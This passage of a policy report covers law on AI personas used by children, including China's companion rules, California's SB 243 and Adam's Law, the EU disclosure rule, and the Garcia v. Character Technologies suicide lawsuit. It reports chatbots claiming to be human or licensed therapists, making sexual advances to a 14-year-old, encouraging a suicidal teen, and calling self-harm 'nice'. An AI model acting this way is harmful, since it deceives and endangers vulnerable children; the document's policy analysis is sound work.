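For an AI Santa, the main question is whether the relationship continues. Duan and colleagues use continuity to separate long-term companionship, which the rules cover, from a single customer-service chat, which they don't. A two-minute call on Christmas Eve is more like the customer-service chat. Tavus's 2025 Santa, which had long-term memory and contacted users who forgot to get in touch, would show all four of Dong and Wang's signs.

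*China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a test that the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed for whether the draft rules covered a system. The system would have to meet at least two of three criteria: it detects the user's emotions, it uses the results in its replies, and it has a structured empathetic style. An AI Santa that hears a child is sad about a dead fish and offers condolences might meet all three in a single call. But Hong was interpreting a draft that covered "emotional interaction" without requiring it to be continuing.

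The rules would almost certainly not cover the scripted Elinor episodes, because they teach a science lesson and end. They would probably cover an open-ended Elinor who talked to a child every day. Her makers could argue that a rabbit is not a "natural person", the legal term for a human being, but the argument is weak because Elinor thinks and talks like a human. The rules don't define "virtual intimate relationship", so if a character told a child that they were best friends forever, a regulator might even apply that phrase and ban it.

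The education exemption doesn't make clear how the rules apply to AI teachers. A tutoring chatbot that remembers which sums a pupil got wrong is still teaching. If it also remembers that she had a bad day and asks about it the next evening, it starts to offer continuing emotional support. Good human teachers do both, so a company that wants to stay exempt has a reason to make its tutor colder. Dong and Wang propose listing simulated teacher–student relationships among the services the rules cover, while excluding tools that only explain schoolwork. Under the present wording, Mr Miller, the art-teacher bot, would probably need a parent's consent to befriend a 12-year-old, and the ban would apply if the bot became romantic.

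### Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao withdraw

Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba removed custom characters from their chatbots, three of China's biggest, around the time the rules took effect. Tencent took the feature out of Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance told users that Doubao's characters would go offline on 15 July, and Alibaba set a date of 10 July for user-created characters on Qwen, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). Qwen's users lost their conversations, while Doubao's had until 15 October to save theirs.

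The companies went further than the rules, which still allow adults to have AI partners and relatives. They may have decided that checking ages and assessing the safety of many user-made characters was not worth the effort in a general-purpose app. ByteDance moved the activity to its separate companion app, Maoxiang, by directing Doubao's users there.

The withdrawn characters included tutors as well as romantic companions. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) notes that people had used them for language learning and for writing scenarios. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that users were grieving for their companions and that some suspected the government of trying to raise the birth rate.

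Chen Liang, a law dean quoted by Xinhua, expects the rules to push companies away from maximising engagement and towards healthier products. So far the clearest effect has been companies withdrawing services. Sixth Tone reports that some users moved from Doubao and Qwen to several other chatbots, which began asking for identity documents.

There seem to be no reports of penalties under the new rules, or of how many minors still talk to AI relatives. The easiest way for a minor to get around the ban is probably to borrow an adult's phone. For example, a widow may legally have an AI version of her husband, and the system would not necessarily detect that her grandson was using it.

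### Fake clinicians and companion bans in the United States

American states have mostly limited professional roles rather than family ones. California's AB 489, in effect since January 2026, forbids AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. The law covers a system's behavior as well as its advertising, so it could apply to a "therapist" bot that claims years of training. Illinois went further in August 2025 by banning AI therapy itself, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists there can still use AI for tasks such as scheduling. Nevada had already barred companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care.

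Campaigners have also tried to use older laws. In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities to investigate therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's platforms. They argued that the bots were practising medicine without a licence. That argument applies only to professions that require a licence, so it wouldn't cover Rey, who told Emma to stop taking her medication but didn't claim to be a doctor.

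Other proposals would keep children away from companion chatbots regardless of persona. The federal GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify every user's age. The bill as introduced would also stop chatbots from claiming to be licensed professionals. Its definition of a companion includes systems designed to simulate friendship, so the ban could cover an AI Santa that remembers earlier conversations with a child.

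California's legislature passed a similar but more conditional bill, AB 1064, in 2025. It would have allowed companion chatbots for children only if they were not foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual conversation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because its broad restrictions might amount to a total ban for minors. His reading was plausible, since no company can prove that a language model will never do something. A year later, he signed a narrower ban, the four-year pause on toys with companion chatbots.

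Xin (2026), in *Value Embedding and Procedural Defence*, contrasts China's draft with earlier companion laws in New York and California. Xin argues that the American laws assume users are rational, let them manage their own relationship with the AI, and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, whereas China's draft assumes users are vulnerable and tries to protect their relationships with other people. The American approach is reasonable for many adults but suits young children poorly, and the proposals for minors have moved towards China's view.

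### Should the law limit roles?

The best argument for limiting roles is that a company can comply before anything goes wrong. The company knows whether it is selling an AI grandmother to children, and a regulator can check by opening the app. A rule about conduct, like the New Mexico order against romantic conversations with minors, requires the company to control millions of private conversations. Role limits also help parents, who would otherwise have to judge a deadbot by its advertising while grieving themselves.

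A ban also removes any benefit the role might have. The American professionals surveyed about bereaved children were divided, but most saw some value in a likeness that the parent had helped to prepare. China's rules do not allow a dying mother and her son to make one together. Nobody has tested deadbots on bereaved children, so the ban may be preventing serious harm or denying some children comfort. Caution makes sense, at least for young children, because lifting a ban is easier than undoing the confusion of a child who thought his mother was coming back.

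The ban's unclear boundaries are a bigger problem for older children. Many teenagers on Character.AI wrote interactive stories in which one chatbot played a whole cast. If the heroine has a grandfather, the chatbot is playing a relative, but not the teenager's own. China's rules don't say whether this counts as a "virtual relative". A company that fears closure will probably remove the feature, as Doubao and Qwen did, and the teenager will lose the story. Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by banning only systems that present themselves as the child's own relative.

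Age checks affect adults as well as children. To keep a 13-year-old from an AI boyfriend, a company has to establish that its other users are adults, which may mean collecting identity documents alongside intimate conversations. Xin, interviewed in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), said that regulators would have to keep balancing users' autonomy against their protection. Character.AI's bankruptcy sale shows what can happen to such records, although China's rules restrict companies from passing chats to third parties.

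In the United States, a ban on fictional roles would also face a free-speech challenge. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that games are protected speech, and a company could argue that an AI cartoon hero deserves the same protection. Laws against fake clinicians are less vulnerable to such a challenge because states have long punished people who falsely claim to be doctors. In 2025, the Court upheld age checks for sexual websites, but that ruling concerned material that states may already keep from children.

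The Chinese rules strengthen the free-speech objection because they also forbid content that violates "core socialist values" or promotes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for unwelcome accounts of history. The same officials can therefore decide which characters a child may talk to and what an AI playing a historical figure may tell her about the past.

Role limits also miss much of the harm that testers have found. Your Homework Helper told Amir that gummies were fairly safe, and young users complained that bots in many different roles became romantic. Banning art teacher bots would not have fixed the model behind Mr Miller. But a better model doesn't solve the problem with bots that play a dead grandmother or a licensed therapist, because even a polite and careful system has to make up the grandmother's opinions or pretend to have qualifications.

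A narrow law could ban AI versions of a child's own dead relatives, at least for young children. It could also ban AI characters from using false professional titles with users of any age. AI versions of Santa and cartoon heroes need different rules, because the danger depends on how long the conversations last, what the system remembers and whether the conversations turn romantic. China's minors' mode, with its time limits and blocked characters, is a better model for those rules than its ban on AI relatives.

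## California's reminder rule, and whether telling children it is AI works

China forbids companies to offer children an AI grandmother. California allows it, but a 2025 law, SB 243, requires a company that knows a child's age to tell the child that they are talking to AI. Disclosure leaves families more choice than a ban. But it helps only if the child sees and understands it, and the few experiments with children have had conflicting results on whether it then changes how they treat the AI.

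### What SB 243 requires

SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that offer companion chatbots to people in California, and it defines these chatbots much as the state's later ban on chatbot toys does. The law can apply even if a company doesn't market its chatbot as a companion. Eichen and Leong, in *Adam's Law* (2026), expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots too.

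The law excludes bots that only handle customer service, office work or technical help, and video-game characters that can talk only about the game. It also excludes stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor say things likely to stir the user's emotions. A smart speaker that answers a child's question about fish is exempt, but it might not be if it spoke in the voice of the child's dead grandmother.

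If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must clearly notify users of any age that the chatbot isn't human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test. When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell her she is talking to AI. It must also remind her at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that she should take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

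Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. But a company that never checks ages may not know that a user is 12. It then has to give her only the notice required when a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human.

### Adam's Law replaces the three-hour reminder

When Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter AB 1064 in 2025, he promised a new bill that would build on SB 243, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. In September 2026 he signed that bill, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the bill.

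Adam's Law deletes SB 243's notice to known minors and its three-hour reminder. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) replaces them with stricter duties for companies that let children use companion chatbots. They must tell children that they are dealing with AI, in language and a format suited to children, and repeat this "periodically during extended interactions". Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for at most one hour per session and two hours a day. With those limits, few children would reach a three-hour reminder.

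The old duties appear to end on 1 January 2027, and the new ones start on 1 July. For those six months, California may have no specific rule requiring companion chatbots to tell known minors that they are AI, although the reasonable-person notice will remain. Another bill to revise the old rules stalled in August, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026).

Adam's Law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion, or that it understands the child because of a special relationship. An AI grandmother makes most of these claims when she says she loves the child and has known her since birth. The law may therefore come close to banning AI relatives for children, though it doesn't mention them. Read literally, the rule would also stop a cartoon rabbit from saying she is curious, which seems excessive. An AI Santa could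 still insist that he is real, as long as he doesn't claim to be human, but he might not be allowed to say he feels jolly.

Families will find it harder to sue under Adam's Law than under SB 243. They must show actual harm to the child, emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress, and there is no $1,000 minimum in damages. Public prosecutors don't have to show harm, and can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

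### Europe's exception for what is obvious

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The rule covers almost any system that converses with people, even in a single exchange. Companies don't have to tell people when it would already be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

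The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* bases the test on an average person and says that authorities should interpret the exception narrowly. An average adult would quickly realise that the Santa on an app is software, but a five-year-old might not. The law firms Covington and Greenberg Traurig say in their summaries of the Commission's draft guidelines that the test depends on the target audience. The compliance company TrustArc reports that the final version is largely the same.

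On that reading, a company selling Santa calls for young children can't rely on what is obvious to their parents. The wording still fits children awkwardly, because "circumspect" doesn't describe most five-year-olds. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the exception means.

The European Commission's final *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) require a child-friendly notice if children may use the system. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant" or saying only that it uses a language model. The system must also disclose that it is AI when a user asks about its nature or seems confused. The bot that told Emma it was a human therapist would break this rule. Tavus's policy of admitting that Santa is an AI when asked would meet only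 part of the guidelines, because they also require a notice at the start.

| | SB 243 | Adam's Law | EU Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies | From January 2026; rules for known minors appear to end in January 2027 | Main duties from July 2027 | From August 2026 |
| Covers | Companion chatbots | Companion chatbots that children may use | Most AI systems that converse with people |
| Opening notice | To known minors, and where a reasonable person would think it human | Suited to a child | Unless the AI is obvious |
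| Reminders | Every three hours for known minors | Periodically in long conversations | Likely to be necessary with children, at no set interval |
| If a child asks | No specific rule | Chatbot must not claim to be human | System must disclose |
| Penalties | Private lawsuits | Civil penalties and private lawsuits | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

### A ten-minute call to Santa

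SB 243 would require a reminder after three hours, so a five-year-old who talks to an AI Santa for ten minutes on Christmas Eve would not hear one. Even if she called for ten minutes every evening from 1 to 24 December, four hours in total, she would probably never hear one, because the three hours apply to a continuing interaction. Her calls would also be too short to reach China's two-hour reminder or the one-hour limit in Adam's Law. Anything the company tells her about Santa therefore has to be in the opening notice.

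California may not require even that. A Santa that forgets each child after the call can't sustain a relationship, so it probably isn't a companion chatbot under California's law. The EU rule does cover a single call. If the Santa remembers the child and contacts them again, both sets of rules probably apply.

A parent usually finds the service, signs up and pays, then hands the phone to the child. A notice on the sign-up page would tell the parent, who already knows the character is AI, but the child wouldn't see it. SB 243 requires the company to inform "the user", which presumably means the child if she is the one talking. The EU guidelines are clearer, because they require notices that children can understand.

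The company might also say that it didn't know it was talking to a child. That is hard to believe if a parent has filled in a form with the child's name, age and favourite toy, but some services give access only to adults. Adam's Law tries to close this loophole by requiring companies either to determine each user's age or to protect everyone as if they were children. Eichen and Leong explain that apps will mostly determine age by receiving an age bracket from the phone's operating system, which records the age when someone sets up the account. A five-year-old using her mother's phone could therefore count as an adult.

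None of these laws makes an exception for parents who want their child to believe in Santa. A company that says "I'm an AI Santa" may comply with SB 243 and still tell the child almost nothing, but a notice she understands may spoil the call her parents paid for.

### Does she notice, understand and act on it?

A notice that a character is AI can fail because the child misses it, misunderstands it, or understands it and carries on as before. A study that measures only one of these problems can make disclosure seem more or less effective than it is.

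The experiments with Dora, Elinor and voice assistants didn't test whether children notice a disclosure. Researchers could easily find out by asking children, after a call, what the voice said before Santa came on. Adam's Law may produce some evidence, because by 2028 companies must test with children and parents whether people can find and use its safety features. But the law requires companies to document only their design decisions, and it doesn't require them to publish the test results.

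Young children probably find it harder to understand the reminder than to notice it. Most of the five- and six-year-olds in the small home study described earlier thought a smart speaker was alive. Children like that could correctly repeat that Grandma is a computer and still believe that the computer misses them. Researchers should therefore ask children what they think the words mean, including whether anyone is there after the call ends, whether Grandma could be lonely that night, and whether she knows what happened at school if nobody told her.

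The most direct evidence on how children respond to this information comes from research on robots. In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (2020), Caroline van Straten and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam had 144 children aged eight and nine interact with a small humanoid robot. One group learned that the robot lacked human capacities such as emotions and self-awareness. These children saw the robot as less human and trusted it less than the other group, but they felt just as close to it.

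A later experiment by the same group, with 168 children aged seven to ten, was less encouraging. Children who learned that a person was controlling the robot thought it less autonomous and less human than the other children did, but they trusted it and felt close to it just as much. The results may differ because children learned different facts about the robot in the two experiments, and knowing that a person is in control may even be a reason to trust it.

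Kim and colleagues' experiment can't establish whether reminders that a chatbot is AI work for 11- to 15-year-olds, because the chatbot that mentioned its lack of feelings was also colder in other ways.

A disclosure should lower a child's trust in only some of what a chatbot says. She should believe it when it correctly says that fish sleep, and doubt it when it says it remembers her goldfish. She can't tell from "I'm AI" which claim to doubt. "I make up stories about Grandma" would be more useful, because she would know what to doubt.

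A child who learns that Santa is software may tell him more secrets because she thinks nobody is listening, although a company may keep the recording and email her wishes to her parents. A notice meant to help her decide what to say should include who else will hear it.

### When a reminder could hurt

In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders may do little for people attached to a chatbot, and could harm some of them. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they point to several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots became strongly attached despite knowing that the chatbot wasn't human. Some people confide in chatbots because software won't judge them or gossip, and confiding brings them closer to the chatbot,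 so reminding them that it isn't human could strengthen their attachment.

The harm would fall mainly on lonely users. Laestadius says that reminding someone that their only source of support isn't human "may backfire by making them feel even more alone". The researchers also warn that reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts in extreme cases.

Children's bonds with fictional characters make the first part of this argument plausible. A ten-year-old can love Percy Jackson while knowing he comes from a book, so she may also love a chatbot that plays him while knowing it is software. She learns nothing new from a reminder every three hours, and she may stop noticing it. The European Commission calls this "banner blindness" and warns companies to avoid it.

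The argument is much weaker for a five-year-old who thinks she is talking to her grandmother. Laestadius was discussing users who knowingly seek out a chatbot, whereas this child has a false belief that a notice might correct. The truth may upset her, and could upset her more after a year of conversations, so there is good reason to tell her early and gently.

The evidence that reminders cause harm is also thin. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe how a reminder could hurt someone, but they don't report an experiment in which one did. They propose research on when to send reminders and when to pause them, and, according to Michigan State University (2026), on the best wording and how reminders affect emotional dependence. Studying the timing is sensible because SB 243's timer could interrupt a teenager at the worst moment of a conversation. The vaguer wording of Adam's Law would let a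 company wait for a better moment, but it would also let a company with a financial interest in long conversations wait too long.

SB 243's reminder combines a statement that the chatbot is AI with advice to take a break, and the advice may work even if the statement doesn't. Researchers could test this by giving some teenagers only the statement, some only the advice, some both and some neither. If most of the benefit comes from the break, ending the session would probably work better than adding another sentence about what the chatbot is.

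### Ways of telling a child

A written label is easy to add and can stay on the screen throughout the conversation. But many five-year-olds can't read it, and it can't be shown during a phone call. Teenagers, who can read it, need it less because they generally already know they are using a chatbot.

A character can also say that it is AI while staying in role. This works well for an invented character, because no parent needs a child to think that a toy panda is alive. The panda could say, "I'm a toy with a computer inside, so I don't really get hungry," and continue the game. It works poorly for Santa, because "AI" can sound like part of his magic. It could be worst for a dead grandmother, because the child would hear her voice say that it isn't really her.

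Before a child talks to an AI grandmother, a different voice should explain what it is. The voice might say, "This is a computer pretending to be Grandma. Grandma didn't say these things." Van Straten's first experiment gives some support for this, because children trusted the robot less when they learned what it lacked, though the robot wasn't pretending to be someone they loved. Researchers could test the explanation with an invented character by having either the character or a narrator give it, then asking the children who was talking.

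Another option is to give the persona an obviously artificial voice, which would remind the child throughout the conversation without interrupting it. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from adults. In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026), 1,485 Americans aged 18 to 77 read answers from a simulated chatbot, and some also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. Those who heard the voice found the system more human and its answers more accurate.

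Cohn and colleagues compared a voice with no voice, so their results don't show whether a robotic voice would reduce trust. Children may simply enjoy one, as many enjoy talking to robots. Under the EU guidelines, a distinctive sound can support a spoken notice but can't replace it.

A company can also brief the parent, who knows what the child understands and can answer her questions later. SB 243 requires only a general warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. A useful briefing would cover what the persona makes up, what it remembers and who keeps the recording, and suggest how to explain this to a child. But some parents, such as those who book Santa calls or Sam's father in the Paren't scenario, may not want to explain it.

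For a five-minute Santa call on speakerphone, a company can reasonably leave it to the parents to explain that Santa is an AI. If a child will talk to the persona alone and often, the company should also explain this to the child, in a voice that isn't the character's.

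## Garcia v. Character Technologies and the duty of care owed to children

California's reminder rule governs what a company tells a child about a chatbot. A duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, also covers how the company designs and runs it. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, was one of the first tests of that duty for AI personas. The judge let most of the suit go ahead, but the parties settled before trial. The judge's reasoning about duty would apply to any chatbot that poses a foreseeable risk, so it remains unclear whether a company owes a child more care when its chatbot plays a teacher or a therapist.

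### Sewell Setzer and the bots he talked to

Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after he turned 14. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies (Character.AI's developer), its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology. Her lawyers' *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Bergman, Marquez-Garrett and colleagues, 2024) gives her account, which never went before a jury.

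Most of Sewell's conversations were with characters from *Game of Thrones*, a fantasy series for adults. He wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one, Daenerys Targaryen. Another, whom he called "auntie", mixed family affection with romance. A bot playing a teacher, Mrs Barnes, offered him extra credit while making sexual advances, according to The Nightly's *Lawsuit claims Character.AI is responsible for teen's suicide*.

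He also talked to at least two bots that presented themselves as mental health professionals. One, whose profile called it a "licensed CBT therapist" (cognitive behavioural therapy, a common treatment for anxiety and depression), had taken part in 27.4 million chats by August 2024. Garcia's lawyers did not have full records of his conversations with these bots, so it is unclear how much he relied on them.

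According to the complaint, Sewell withdrew from his family, left the basketball team and fell asleep in class. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but didn't know about Character.AI. When he told the Daenerys bot he was having suicidal thoughts, it kept returning to the subject. In his last messages, he told the bot he would come home to her, and it encouraged him to.

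### Negligence in four steps

To win a negligence claim, Garcia would have had to prove four things:

1. Duty. The company had to take reasonable care to avoid this kind of harm.
2. Breach. It failed to do so, for example by letting bots hold sexual conversations with a user who had given his age as 14.
3. Causation. The failure contributed to Sewell's death, and the death was a foreseeable result.
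4. Harm. Sewell and his family suffered a loss that the law compensates.

Garcia also claimed that Character.AI was a defective product. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Her other claims included failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and breaking a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16.

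### What the judge decided in May 2025

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the suit. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they could support a claim. Judge Anne Conway's *Order* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) therefore doesn't establish that a chatbot harmed Sewell.

Garcia argued that the company owed Sewell a duty of care because it had a special relationship with him, based on its control of an app it aimed at minors. In Florida, having custody of a person, as a hospital does, can create a duty to prevent their suicide. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of Sewell, and Conway found that Garcia had cited no authority for her broader theory. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, if they can control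 the risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants released the app knowing it was dangerous, and Conway held that this was enough.

A plain assistant with no persona would create the same kind of duty if it posed the same risk to children.

Courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, and an earlier court had rejected a mother's product liability claim blaming a video game for her son's stabbing. Conway separated the app's design from the ideas expressed in it. Garcia could therefore sue over missing age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and characters' human mannerisms, such as saying "uhm".

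A persona includes both design and expression. The mannerisms are part of the design, but Mrs Barnes's lines look more like expression. Responsibility for a persona can also be unclear, because users write many of Character.AI's characters. In a test for the complaint, someone on Garcia's side created a character and instructed it never to kiss anyone, but it did after a few exchanges. This suggests that the company's model can override the instructions of a character's author. The test was small and partisan, but the young users on Discord also complained about bots that turned romantic.

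The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Judge Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The company had compared its characters to video game characters, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained how they were alike. Conway also cited a Supreme Court justice's question about whether a decision made by a language model reflects a human's expressive choice.

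The therapist bots mattered more to the claim of deceptive trade practices. Conway accepted that Garcia had described deceptive conduct in enough detail, including bots that insisted they were human and bots labelled as therapists. Garcia had never alleged that Sewell thought the therapists were licensed, but the claim survived because she alleged that he thought the characters were real.

At trial, the defendants could have argued that Sewell, like most teenagers, knew he was talking to software. If he did know, the deception claim would be weaker. The negligence claim would be less affected, because a company can foresee harm even to a child who knows that a chatbot isn't a person.

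Conway dismissed only one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She also allowed the claims against Google to continue.

### What the settlement left undecided

In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had agreed "in principle", that the terms were undisclosed, and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). There seem to be no reports on whether they finalised it. If Character.AI still owed the families money when it filed for bankruptcy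 in October, they may have had to wait for payment along with its other creditors.

Because the case settled, no jury will decide whether the company was careless or whether its chatbots contributed to Sewell's death. Conway's order is one trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations, and other judges can disagree with it.

No appeals court will review the judge's view of free speech in this case. Two civil liberties groups, CDT and EFF, had supported an immediate appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). So did FIRE, a free-speech organisation, which warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that early decisions about new technologies can become "defaults" for decades.

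It is also uncertain how far Section 230 protects chatbot companies. This federal law generally shields online services from liability for what their users post. According to the summary of Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, courts have rejected this defence for chatbots. Conway's order doesn't rule on it, though Garcia's lawyers had argued that the law doesn't apply because Character.AI creates its chatbots' words itself.

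### Should a therapist persona raise the standard?

An AI persona that plays a teacher or therapist benefits from the trust people place in those professions, but it lacks the training, licences and other safeguards behind that trust. Schools check teachers' backgrounds and supervise them. Every American state requires professionals such as teachers and therapists to report suspected child abuse, and Florida requires everyone to report it. A chatbot called "Therapist" can't report abuse unless the company builds a way for it to do so.

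In the negligence case *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a chiropractor had treated a patient without a medical licence. New York's highest court held that he had to meet the standards of people who could lawfully give the treatment, because he had presented himself as qualified. A court could apply similar reasoning to a company that offers children a "licensed CBT therapist". The company would owe users a duty of care anyway, but the persona would raise the standard it had to meet.

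A formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 gives another reason for a higher standard. It treats a company as careless if it leaves out a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that having trained staff respond to children in crisis costs $200,000 a year, and that missing a crisis causes a loss of $5 million. A maths tutor bot that would miss one crisis in 100 years has an expected loss of $50,000 a year, so the company can reasonably do without the staff. A therapist bot might miss one every five years because distressed children seek it out. Its expected loss is $1 million a year, so doing without the staff is careless. The two bots could run on the same model, but the title "therapist" changes who uses the bot and what they tell it.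 Courts rarely calculate negligence this precisely, but they weigh the same factors.

A higher standard makes less sense for characters in a story. Sewell was playing a *Game of Thrones* character when he talked to Mrs Barnes, and he may never have thought of her as a teacher who could advise him. A company shouldn't have to give every fictional teacher the judgement of a real one, or teenagers couldn't write about bad teachers. The ordinary duty of care already covers sexual conversations with a 14-year-old, whatever character the bot is playing.

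The higher standard should apply when a bot offers the help its title implies, such as advice about depression, or when a child brings it a real problem. The child's age also matters, because a six-year-old may take seriously a pretend doctor's advice that a 16-year-old would see as part of the game.

### Could a chatbot be a mandatory reporter?

If therapist bots should meet a therapist's standard, perhaps they should also report abuse. A child might tell a chatbot something she has told no adult, and a company that ignored it would miss a chance to protect her.

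Automatic reports would create a different problem, because many conversations are fiction. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that one in 1,000 conversations contains a real disclosure of abuse, and that software detects 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would flag 900 real disclosures and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of its reports would be right. Child protection workers would waste time on teenagers' stories and investigate some families because of them.

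Trained people would therefore have to review the flagged conversations before reporting anything. Strangers would read some children's private chats, and children who learned this might stop confiding in the bot. Such review is easier to justify for a small number of therapist bots than for every character on a platform. American law already imposes a more limited duty on online services, which must report apparent child sexual abuse imagery when they become aware of it but don't have to search for it.

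### Television hosts and Santa's phone lines

American regulators have already restricted how broadcasters use characters that children trust. In 1974, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) told broadcasters to stop "host selling", in which the host or a character from a children's programme advertises products to its viewers. The rule still applies to advertisements during or right next to the character's own programme. The FCC reasoned that host selling makes it harder for children to tell programmes from advertisements and takes unfair advantage of their trust in the character.

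The argument about trust applies well to AI personas. A child who knows she is hearing an advertisement may still follow a character's advice as she would a friend's, so a label doesn't make the advertisement fair. The FCC also didn't require proof that a particular advertisement had harmed a particular child. The policy is narrow, since it forbids only the sales pitch and still lets the character entertain children. A similar rule for AI systems would stop the Santa on the Magical Telephone from suggesting that a child buy more minutes. The FCC's policy applies only to television, so it doesn't cover that phone.

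In the late 1980s and early 1990s, a child could call a 900 number, such as one with a message from Santa, and the charge would appear on the family's phone bill. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought cases against companies that advertised 900 numbers to children, objecting that parents had no reasonable way to control the charges. Since 1993, an FTC rule has banned advertising these services to children under 12 unless the service is genuinely educational. Advertisements aimed at teenagers must say that callers under 18 need a parent's permission.

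The FTC was concerned that companies were getting children to spend money that wasn't theirs, so it didn't have to decide whether children believed in Santa or whether the calls upset them. That concern supports requiring a parent's approval before an AI Santa sells anything to a child, but it gives little guidance on what Santa may talk about once a parent has paid. Neither precedent would have helped Sewell much, because both deal with selling and he was in danger from the conversations themselves.

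### Loyalty, safer design and a duty in statute

The law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for a broader legal obligation, a duty of loyalty, which would forbid companies from using people's data and trust against their interests. Doctors and trustees have similar duties. A duty of care is mainly about preventing accidents, while a duty of loyalty would also cover deliberate exploitation, such as an AI grandmother designed to say she will be lonely if the child leaves. It could also apply to a Santa whose maker earns commission on the presents a child asks for. Garcia (2025) raised a related concern when she told the US Senate that chatbots' memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

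Age-appropriate design codes set out what companies must do before a child uses a service. The United Kingdom's code, which took full effect in 2021, has 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use, including connected toys. It requires companies to consider children's best interests, protect their privacy by default and avoid nudging them into giving up more data. But the code is mainly about personal data, so a company could comply even if its bot gave children bad advice. California passed its own design code in 2022, but a federal judge blocked it on free-speech grounds in 2023, and the case has moved between courts since.

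Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on Congress to impose a duty of care on chatbot companies, requiring them to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test for it and publish the results. No federal law specifically requires such tests. The group cites Common Sense Media's finding in October 2026 that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. It argues that a legal duty would probably have led OpenAI to find and fix the problem before release.

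That is plausible, since outsiders found the problem by testing. But regulators would still have to set a standard for how often a chatbot may fail, because "reasonable care" doesn't define one. The tests should cover personas as well as the model behind them. A model that recommends a hotline as a plain assistant might not do so when playing Eeyore. An Eeyore chatbot told an adult posing as a 13-year-old that self-harm sounded nice.

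The FTC began an inquiry in September 2025 that could provide better evidence. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to explain how they assess and limit harm to children. According to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots* (2025), the agency also asked how they make money from engagement and how they develop and approve characters. Their answers could show whether anyone checks a therapist bot before children can use it. Lennett (2025), in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*, notes that such orders are for broad studies, not specific enforcement actions.

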